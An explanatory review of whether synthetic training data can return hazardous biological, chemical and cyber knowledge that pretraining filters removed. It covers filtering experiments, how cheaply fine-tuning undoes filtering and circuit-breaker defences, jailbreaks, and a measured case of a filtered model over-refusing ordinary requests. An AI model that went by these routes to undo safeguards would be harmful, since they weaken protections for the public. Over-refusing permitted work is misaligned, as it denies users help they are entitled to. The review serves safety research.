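# How synthetic data can return hazardous knowledge filtered out of a model's training data

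## What is filtered out of training data, and how does synthetic data get in?

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gets most of its knowledge from the text its developer trains it on. Hazardous knowledge is facts and procedures that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Some developers try to keep a model from ever learning it by deleting text about weapons before training begins, which is called pretraining filtering.

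Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote or rewrote, and this can undermine their filtering. Suppose a developer deletes the virology papers that worry its biosecurity staff from its web corpus. The corpus now has little biology in it, and the developer wants its new model to help students, so it has an older model write a few million biology lessons and adds them to the training data. The older model was trained on a corpus that still included the virology papers. Most of its lessons cover photosynthesis or cell division, but a few discuss how viruses adapt to new hosts, and some of the detail in those comes from the deleted papers. The new model may therefore learn part of the papers' content, even though the developer can truthfully state that its web corpus held none of them.

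Here, the generator is the older, unfiltered model, the student is the new model, and reintroduction is the return of the deleted knowledge. How much reintroduction can occur depends on what developers filter, when in training they filter it, and how much generated text they add.

### Why delete text when a model can learn to refuse?

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists five safeguards in current use: pretraining data filtering, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. The most familiar post-training technique is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests.

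Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can partly compensate by monitoring what users send and blocking harmful responses. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and alter them, and nobody can recall the copies (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Users can fine-tune the model, meaning they train it a little further on text they choose, and this quickly weakens its safeguards. *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid earlier attempts at tamper-proofing. One of the stronger defences tested in the paper, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, soon failed even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia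 articles.

EleutherAI, the non-profit lab that co-wrote the paper, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model with no idea how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses a question about bombs. A developer could instead try to remove the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic chose to filter the training data because it is hard to unlearn all the hazardous knowledge without damaging the model's other abilities.

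*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, groups filtering, unlearning and distillation as "capability limitation". In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a generator. Grouping this with filtering is slightly awkward, because an unfiltered generator could return the knowledge that filtering removed.

Closed models can also benefit from filtering, because monitors miss some attacks. A filtered model can still use information in a document it is given, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive biology out of a closed model's weights and supply it to vetted researchers on request. With open weights, the company couldn't restrict access this way, because anyone could give the model the document.

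### Where the filter runs

Developers train a model in stages, each with text from different sources. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these stages in unusual detail. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Four of the six models were pretrained on 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other text. Midtraining continues next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more long documents, worked reasoning and instructions. Post-training then makes the model useful as an assistant, partly by training it to copy demonstrations and partly through reinforcement learning, in which a checking program scores the model's attempts and training favours the successful ones.

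The later stages use much less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining and 45 billion in post-training. Midtraining and post-training together make up about 3% of the total.

Filters mostly run on the large datasets used early in training. Chen and colleagues used a classifier, a small model that sorts text, to score every document in the pretraining corpus for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They deleted documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues started with a cruder method, flagging any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. Their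 stronger filter deleted every flagged document, removing 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to check the flagged midtraining documents and deleted 4.96% of midtraining documents.

They had good reason to filter midtraining data as well, because about 30% of it was academic text, where one would expect to find dual-use biology (knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons). They did no post-training, so they had no data to filter at that stage.

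Synthetic data has tended to enter late in training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining sources of web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and Wikipedia. In its midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, sources labelled synthetic make up about 57%. Some are named after the model that generated them, such as the reasoning traces from Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini. A developer that followed this recipe but filtered only the web crawl would leave most of the model-written text unexamined.

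The division is less clear in more recent models, because their developers also use synthetic text in pretraining. The 20 trillion tokens used to pretrain NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) include synthetic web text and instruction-style examples of the kind developers used to save for post-training.

### What generators write

Instruction-answer pairs are questions or requests with a reply attached. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and had a Qwen3 model from Alibaba turn each one into a quiz question. When NVIDIA added these questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training, that model's score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from about 40 to 50. So a model can learn facts from generated text, even late in training. In this case, every fact was supplied to the generator from a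 Wikipedia article.

Reasoning traces include the working as well as the answer. *K2-Horizon* had two generators, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solve about 250 million mathematics problems, many as simple as whether a large number is prime. Each training document contains the problem, the working and the answer, in that order. The generators are given no textbook or web page with the problem, so any theorem in the working comes from what the generator learned in training.

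Textbook-style material explains a subject to a learner. The same team had GPT-OSS-120B rewrite the mathematics traces as study guides that teach the method behind each solution, which produced 566 billion tokens. For other texts, including lesson plans, the team gave the generator eight documents from a search of its web corpus and told it to draw on them.

The largest volumes of synthetic data come from rewriting web pages. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of such text. The generator takes a good page, such as one on pruning roses, and turns it into questions and answers, retells it in a teacher's tone, or states the same content more concisely.

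Most of this text goes into training without anyone checking that it is correct. The *K2-Horizon* team did not compare the mathematics solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. It argued that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps. It did discard documents that were broken throughout, such as those that stopped halfway or repeated themselves endlessly. This approach seems reasonable for mathematics. Checking for correctness would not help keep a subject out of a model anyway, because a hazardous passage can be accurate.

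### How much of the mix is synthetic

There is no typical share of synthetic data in training. Two reports from September 2026 describe the extremes. *OPEN-1B* describes a small model whose developers wanted every step open to audit. *It's All Training* presents SYNTH, a corpus meant to replace all the usual training stages with generated text.

| Source | Text in the mix | Synthetic part |
|---|---|---|
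| *OPEN-1B* | about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% from the web | no model-written collection among its four sources |
| Sirovatka and colleagues | 20 trillion tokens | over 8 trillion generated; about 40% if all of it went in |
| *K2-Horizon* | 22 trillion tokens of pretraining | about 10 trillion, or 45% |
| *Olmo 3* | 100 billion tokens of midtraining | about 57% |
| *It's All Training* | the whole curriculum | all of it |

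These totals cover all subjects, and much of the text is mathematics and code, so they don't show how much of it touches on virology. But when a generator writes trillions of tokens, even a very small fraction on a hazardous subject is a lot of text. If the total were 10 trillion tokens, one in a hundred thousand would be 100 million tokens.

Developers also train on synthetic text released by other developers. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026) come from NVIDIA's released pretraining data, which mixes crawled and generated text. The *K2-Horizon* team used the same collection, and about three quarters of the web portion it kept was synthetic. Anyone who trains on such a release depends on NVIDIA's choice of generators and on what, if anything, the developers of those generators filtered out. For instance, EleutherAI notes that OpenAI reports some safety filtering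 for GPT-OSS but does not describe the method or say how much it removed.

It is possible to track which model wrote synthetic data. The K2-Horizon team removed the outputs of particular Qwen and Llama models from NVIDIA's instruction data, which it could do only because the records showed which model had written each output.

### What a proxy benchmark measures

Researchers check whether a filter worked by testing the model on a proxy benchmark, which covers harmless knowledge close to the hazardous kind, because a public exam on building weapons would itself be hazardous. The usual one is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has roughly 1,200 four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. One question is which viral vector, a tool of gene therapy, works well in both dividing and non-dividing cells.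 EleutherAI describes the material as prerequisite knowledge for biological risk and not unsafe in itself.

A low score is easier to interpret than a high one, because a model that lacks the prerequisite knowledge probably also lacks the dangerous knowledge that builds on it. A high-scoring model may have that dangerous knowledge, or it may just be good at biology. If a filtered model's score rises after training on synthetic data, that is a warning, but it falls well short of proving that the model regained anything usable in a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues also note that real biological risk may depend on abilities that a written quiz doesn't test, such as interpreting images and using tools.

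A model can also easily beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. Guessing at random gets 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46%. They had trained their own unfiltered model only until it passed 50%, so it barely beat that rule on the public version of the test. They responded with two stricter versions. One drops the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. Scores on different versions of the test are therefore not interchangeable.

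### Knowledge and propensity

All of this concerns knowledge, meaning specific facts and methods. Developers also worry about propensities, meaning tendencies in behaviour, such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests. Filtering seems to affect the two differently. In 2025, two other groups, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of training data. Both found that, after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggested that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it.

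O'Brien and colleagues, who had much more success filtering biology, offer an explanation they call speculative. They suggest that a model can be toxic without any precise information, so toxicity doesn't depend on a particular set of documents, and deleting some toxic ones has little effect. But a laboratory method is precise, and a model can learn it only from the few documents that contain it, so deleting those documents removes the method.

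If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the same feature that makes knowledge easy to filter could make it easy to reintroduce, because a few generated documents might be enough to restore a method. Their account is also relevant to a proposal by Chen and colleagues to filter out papers on how AI systems might deceive or sabotage. Chen and colleagues hope this would make models both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it. O'Brien and colleagues' account supports the hope about capability more than the hope about inclination.

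## How well does filtering work, and how much text undoes it?

Reintroduction is a problem only if filtering removed some knowledge, and it is easy only if a modest amount of text restores that knowledge. Researchers have measured both, and their results appear to conflict because they defined recovery differently.

### What a filtered model loses

O'Brien and colleagues ran the fullest public test of filtering for biological risk. They trained a set of language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. The others had the same design and amount of training, but were trained only on text that had passed the strong filter or the weak one. On the stricter 868-question version of WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model scored about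 43% and the filtered models about 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Filtering halved the model's margin above chance, from 18 points to 9. On the version of the test that scores each answer separately, the filtered models fell to chance. Some of the remaining 9 points may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of viruses.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no drop in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, and running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training. But their models were weak by current standards. Filtering can't remove much biology from a model that would have learned little anyway, so the result doesn't reliably predict what filtering would do to a frontier model.

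Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that filtering cut their model's lead over guessing on WMDP questions by one third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, and even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject. They had chosen a filtering threshold that spared ordinary chemistry and biology, and their tests of harmless abilities showed no significant drop. They did not check whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge, and listed that as future work.

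Both groups deleted whole documents. If a long, harmless article contains one worrying paragraph, this method either discards the whole article or leaves the paragraph in the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any real dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces those tokens.

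One study measured the effect of filtering by how much less computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained with document filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. When tokens were replaced instead, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one of them answered an open question by saying that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

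Filtering could make a model harder to control if the model can no longer recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model with medical tokens replaced refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. Rathi and Radford suspect that the task was easy for this model because it only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

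Filtering also seems, so far, to have a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this when filtering either documents or tokens. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, after removing text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They suggest that a small model's skill on any subject comes mostly from its general grasp of language, which filtering leaves intact, while a larger model also learns the subject itself, so filtering removes more of its skill.

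### How much text brings it back

To test how well filtering resists further training, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the subject they had removed, using a collection of 24,453 documents that accompanies WMDP-Bio. They trained on the collection twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models' scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. Defences added after training had failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which broke one of those defences, did not restore any of the filtered models' missing biology knowledge.

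This is a good result compared with the alternatives, but O'Brien and colleagues call 305 million tokens "not a very large amount". Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. The test also gave back less than 1% as much text as the filter removed. The fine-tuning collection contained about 150 million distinct tokens, while the deleted pretraining documents would hold around 40 billion if they were of average length.

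Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and dispute that the missing information explains the models' slower relearning. However, these runs were short, at 293 updates each.

Filtering held up far less well in another relearning test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on PubMed, a collection of medical papers. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict PubMed text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered web pages. With token filtering, it needed 230,000. Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger defence, which periodically trains the model to get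 worse at predicting the deleted documents during pretraining. This raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times the figure for document filtering alone.

A novel's worth of papers is too little to teach a model medicine, so some of the fine-tuned model's apparent recovery was probably familiarity with the format of research papers. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages and was then tested on research papers, whereas the fine-tuned model had just been trained on research papers. That training gave it a chance to pick up their abstracts, section headings and stock phrases, which would make the test papers easier to predict.

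Roland and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this problem. Their unfiltered model trained on text from the same sources as the test, and even the filtered models saw plenty of scientific papers on other subjects. They fine-tuned on about 500,000 tokens from each removed subject, five times what Glarou and Jaggi's model needed. This restored a good deal of the lost ability in the smallest models but little in the largest. They still expect an attacker with much more text to recover part of it.

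Fine-tuning may be the wrong comparison for synthetic data, because generated text is mixed in with the rest of the training data. Another experiment by Roland and colleagues is a closer match. They hid the labels on half of their training data, so the filter left in about half of the text on each subject it was supposed to remove. That was roughly 20 million tokens per subject, scattered through a corpus of 16 billion. On average, the resulting model predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. Filtering out half of the text therefore had much less than half the effect of filtering out all of it.

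Rathi and Radford saw a similar pattern when they deliberately mislabelled some tokens. When the classifier was accurate to begin with, even a small increase in errors made filtering significantly less effective. They also warn that the favourable trend with model size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter missed. The same concern would apply to a few examples that a generator put back.

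### Models of proteins and genomes

Some models train on biological sequences instead of prose. A protein language model, for example, learns to fill in missing amino acids in a sequence, which also helps it predict the effects of mutations. Developers of such models often release the weights, and several have removed viral sequences from the training data as a precaution.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins mostly intact. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size, much as it had for language models. Fine-tuning the filtered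 models on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. This took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip for the 3-billion-parameter model, the most expensive case, at an estimated cost of $47 to $79. The smallest models had caught up with the unfiltered ones by the first evaluation.

Filtering has had similar problems in genomic models, which process DNA sequences. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced the BioRiskEval tests and found that fine-tuning could, in some cases, quickly recover excluded viral knowledge. They also trained a very simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it detected some of the relevant signals without any fine-tuning. Presumably the models had learned these signals from the sequences that remained in their training data. If so, no filter aimed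 only at viruses could have kept them out.

Maiwald and colleagues cite work by Black and others on Evo 2, a genomic model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities. But there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the ability lost to filtering the fine-tuning restored.

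### Why the results differ

Undoing filtering takes about as much computing for language models as for protein models, so the cost of computing does not support the conclusion that filtering works for language and fails for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50, and that anyone who already has suitable text could undo the safeguard for under $100. They describe such a run as recovering the lost performance, which is too strong, since the fine-tuned models still trailed the unfiltered one. Even so, the headline figures of 10,000 steps for language and $80 for proteins look far apart mostly because they use different units.

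The table shows how much text each group used. The shares are worked out from the published totals and are approximate.

| Test | Text used to relearn | Share of pretraining tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | 0.06% | quiz scores still below the unfiltered model |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | 0.1 million | 0.0005% | caught up at predicting medical papers |
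| Roland and colleagues, 5 billion | 0.5 million | 0.0005% | recovered little |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion (proteins) | up to 1.4 billion | 0.4% | caught up almost fully |

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their protein models on the same sequences that the filter had removed, and they used far more text relative to pretraining than O'Brien and colleagues did. The collection that O'Brien and colleagues used was tiny compared with the deleted documents, and it might not have contained the answers to the quiz.

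The tests also differ in how closely they match the training. A protein model is trained to fill in viral sequences and then tested on the same task, whereas a language model is trained on papers and then tested on facts it may have seen once, in different words, or not at all. The language model would probably recover more slowly, even if filtering had done the same damage to both.

Maiwald and colleagues' results are evidence against another possible explanation, that viruses resemble one another enough for a model to relearn many of them from a few. When they filtered only some viral families, performance on the others mostly held up, which suggests that a model needs examples from the particular family. They find this somewhat encouraging, because it means that controlling access to a limited set of data could help. The finding also fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion about laboratory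 methods.

The amount of text matters less than whether it contains the missing material, so it is hard to name a safe quantity of synthetic data. Training a filtered model on 300 million tokens of loosely related biology might restore little of what was filtered out, while a much smaller amount that covered the right facts could do more harm.

### What hazardous text costs

O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing for fine-tuning is cheap, but their case for filtering open-weight models depends on the text being expensive. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. From this, O'Brien and colleagues infer that a good fine-tuning collection could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time to build. They expect genuinely dangerous material to be even harder to assemble, since the attacker would need people who can recognise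 it.

The argument is plausible but has gaps. The $200,000 covered test questions as well as documents, so it doesn't show what the text alone cost. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody understands how the effort spent on a collection relates to how well it works. The argument also fails where the data is free. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding sequences out of their $80 figure because most of the relevant protein data is already public.

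A knowledgeable generator weakens the argument further, because it can replace much of the expert labour. Someone building a collection by hand has to find the relevant papers, judge which ones matter and extract the useful parts. A model trained on those papers has learned some of their content and can restate it for the price of running the model. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, generating as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning test would cost about $300.

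A deliberate attacker who can freely use a generator that knows the subject can ask it directly, and has little reason to retrain a filtered model. The more serious case is a developer who commissions trillions of tokens of lessons, worked answers and rewritten web pages, and unintentionally gets hazardous text among them at no extra cost. If one token in 100,000 were hazardous, a 10-trillion-token corpus would contain 100 million hazardous tokens, equal to two thirds of the distinct text in O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning collection.

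This comparison probably overstates the danger in some ways. A generator can misremember, and much of what it writes on a subject will be introductory. The text would also be far sparser than anything Roland and colleagues tested. In their experiment with missing labels, about one token in 800 on a given subject was enough for the model to learn most of it, whereas here the share would be one in a hundred thousand. But O'Brien and colleagues' argument from cost doesn't apply, because it assumes that someone must go looking for the text, and here the developer supplies it.

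### What a filtered model can look up

O'Brien and colleagues also tested how well filtered models use text supplied with a question. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Given the abstract with each question, filtered and unfiltered models both answered well. Circuit breaking, the defence that Wikipedia text had undone, kept models from answering well even with the abstract. But when the researchers combined supplied text with fine-tuning, every defence they tried failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

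In a footnote, they played down the risk from search tools, reasoning that if a model can find the information online, so can its user, and the model adds little.

In a 2026 post on X, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided that filtering was a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and stolen weights matter much less if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. But removing only text directly about weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei thought that making it work would mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had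 tried filtering the material models find this way too, but did not find it reassuring enough. It preferred classifiers that monitor the conversation, because it can update them when someone finds a new attack.

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but asked for the evidence behind it. O'Brien wanted to know how careful the filtering was, whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether the tests were written quizzes or tasks that an agent had to carry out. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. In O'Brien's work, replacing the flagged text with general biology had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biological knowledge, which suggests that the trade-off Wei described may be less severe than it looks.

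O'Brien also questioned whether one model has to serve everyone. A company could train a filtered model, make a copy, and teach the missing material only to the copy, which it would offer to registered biologists. Most users would get the filtered version and probably never notice. This idea has some support from Rathi and Radford, who found that a developer could restore the filtered subject fairly efficiently after pretraining. Roland and colleagues propose a cheaper arrangement, in which a single model stores each sensitive subject in a part that the company can switch off. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post on that work, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. The post also acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

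Another participant in the discussion applied Wei's objection to a perfect filter, one that removes every trace of the dangerous subject and harms nothing else. The model could still search the web, read what it found and reason about it. Stopping that would require a model that refuses to do so or a monitor that catches it, and a company that had either working reliably would not need the filter.

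This argument is strong for closed models, though it depends on a more reliable monitor than anyone has built. It is weaker for open-weight models, as O'Brien pointed out, because monitoring and refusals offer little protection there, and filtering may be the only safeguard. The value of filtering depends on the relevant text being hard to find, and so does the argument about cost. A user who wants to fine-tune a filtered model on that text, or give it to the model as a document, has to obtain it first. If synthetic data has already put the content into the weights, the user doesn't need the text, and the model can help with things that a quick search wouldn't turn up.

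O'Brien (2026) has since become more pessimistic, arguing that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe and worrying that *Deep Ignorance* had painted "a too rosy picture". O'Brien called the footnote about search tools a mistake because it was based on a chatbot that fetches facts a person could have found, whereas current models carry out long pieces of work. O'Brien knows how to program and still gets enormous help from many Claude agents that run experiments around the clock. By the same logic, a model could greatly help someone who already has all the papers.

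O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve. A lasting defence would have to stop an open-weight model from learning the dangerous subject later and from reasoning about it when a user supplies text on the subject. O'Brien thinks that this will take new science and that developers have barely begun to invest in it.

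## How can a generator's knowledge reach a filtered model?

An unfiltered generator has learned some of what the filter removed, but the filtered model can learn only what appears in the generator's output. How much appears depends on the generator's task. A generator that writes a textbook chapter from memory can draw on anything it has learned, while one that tidies up a web page mostly repeats the page.

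### Writing from memory

In closed-book generation, the developer supplies a topic and the generator supplies the content. Microsoft popularised the method with its phi family of small models. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a model for writing Python that was trained on 6 billion tokens of selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

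The next model, phi-1.5, extended the method to general knowledge. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material on science, daily life and how people think. All of the training data was synthetic except for 6 billion tokens of code. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on 95 billion tokens of filtered web pages and code. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gets 25%, phi-1.5 scored 37.6% and the web-trained model 30.9%.

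Much of what phi-1.5 knew must have come from the generator's memory, since phi-1.5 had seen almost no ordinary web pages. But samples of web text in the prompts may have supplied some of the facts, and training on textbook exercises is good practice for exams. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, point out that the phi models are poor at recalling facts, which their developers never set out to teach. A few billion tokens of general lessons probably pass on common knowledge much better than obscure knowledge.

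Cosmopedia is a larger, open dataset in the same style. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report from the data company DatologyAI, it contains over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral. Its prompts cover a fixed set of topics. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes a version that instead used keywords drawn at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model such as Mistral-7B wrote a textbook chapter on each keyword. If the keyword were the name of a pathogen, the chapter's definitions and worked examples would come from what the model had learned about it in training.

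The developer controls the subject of a closed-book lesson but has little control over its details. Such lessons therefore leave the most room for filtered knowledge to reach the model, and developers may not need them. DatologyAI's researchers found that training on plain summaries of web pages worked as well as training on Cosmopedia, which suggests that the lessons help largely because they pack more information into each token. However, the researchers compared average scores on general benchmarks, and a developer who wants specialist knowledge that its own corpus lacks might still prefer the lessons.

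### Rewriting a supplied document

Source-grounded rewriting should pass on much less of the generator's knowledge. If the generator only rephrases a page that has already passed the filter, the new version contains no information that wasn't on the page. The generator doesn't need to know the subject. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, recommend small models for rewriting and note that even shuffling sentences or translating them into French makes text more useful for training. DatologyAI's researchers saw little gain from using models with more than 3 billion parameters for rewriting.

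In practice, developers ask for more than rephrasing. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven prompts to turn a small set of documents into a large training corpus. One has the generator describe the text's implications, including consequences the text doesn't state. Others have it write a case study, a discussion between two readers, or an explanation in the manner of a knowledgeable teacher. The prompts also instruct the generator to stick strictly to the source, which is meant to discourage it from making things up but also rules out adding true facts from memory.

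In *Safety Pretraining*, the toxicity study mentioned earlier, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite harmful web pages as safer, more educational text. One page was little more than a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a mother tells her child that such killings were often connected to racism. The caption offered no explanation, so the generator supplied one, as the researchers wanted. It also had the child describe people hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention. A generator explaining a terse virology abstract to students would have to fill gaps in a similar way.

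The rewriting in *Safety Pretraining*, which produced over 100 billion tokens, also preserves the source's information on purpose. The researchers wanted to remove toxic language without losing historical and scientific facts, so they kept the facts and added context and warnings. This makes sense for reducing toxicity, but rewriting a paper on a dangerous laboratory method this way would put the method back into the training data with a warning attached. A developer therefore has to filter documents before rewriting them, or filter the rewritten versions as carefully as the originals.

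### Reasoning on the way to an answer

Models often state facts that nobody asked for, because doing so helps them recall other facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked models simple factual questions with reasoning switched on and off. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered incorrectly without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right one.

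The researchers tested whether the facts themselves were helping by extracting them from the reasoning traces, deleting any that gave away the answer, and giving the rest to the same model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement, while meaningless filler of similar length recovered much less. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that forcing models to leave their thinking step empty made their recall 6.9% worse on average.

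As a result, a trace can contain filtered knowledge even if the question and answer are both harmless. Suppose a developer has a generator answer pharmacology exam questions. To rule out the three wrong options for each question, the generator may describe what each compound does and how it differs from the others. A filter that checked only the question and the final answer would miss these descriptions.

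Developers often keep only the traces that reach the correct answer, which probably makes the problem worse. On one set of questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that traces with no factual errors led to the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one error. The gap is partly due to hard questions, which produce more factual errors and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. Selecting for correct answers therefore tends to select for accurate facts, which is what a developer normally wants.

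The amount of science in such data can be small. NVIDIA lists about 30 million samples in the post-training data for its Llama-Nemotron models, of which 708,920, or about 2%, are on science. It also lists how many samples each generator wrote, including 1.2 million from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The other checks that developers describe have different purposes. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write practice tasks and worked sessions for models that operate a computer by typed commands. The filters it lists remove overlap with test questions, passages that reveal the generator's identity, and responses containing Chinese characters.

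### Learning from probabilities

A student model trained on generated text receives only the token that the generator produced at each position. Fuller distillation trains the student to match the probabilities that the generator assigned to all possible tokens at that position.

Those probabilities can reveal words that appear nowhere in the text. For example, a harmless web page might say that a team purified a protein "by a standard method" without naming it. A generator that has read the team's papers may give the method's name a high probability at that point, and the student is then trained towards that name. Over billions of tokens, such hints could add up to a good deal of knowledge, and inspecting the text alone would not reveal them. Even ordinary generated text may carry signals that readers can't see, which complicates screening.

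The closest evidence comes from work, cited by Rathi and Radford, in which researchers made a model unlearn a subject and then trained a new student model to imitate it. The student performed as well as a model trained only on harmless data, though O'Brien and colleagues note that these students had at most 500 million parameters. The result suggests that a student learns what the generator's outputs express, and not necessarily everything stored in the generator's weights. An unfiltered generator that has never unlearned anything would presumably express a lot more.

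### Pages that models have already published

Developers collect some synthetic text unintentionally, because people publish web pages written by models and developers gather them along with other web data. Any generator, closed-book or not, could have written the text, and the page may not be labeled as synthetic.

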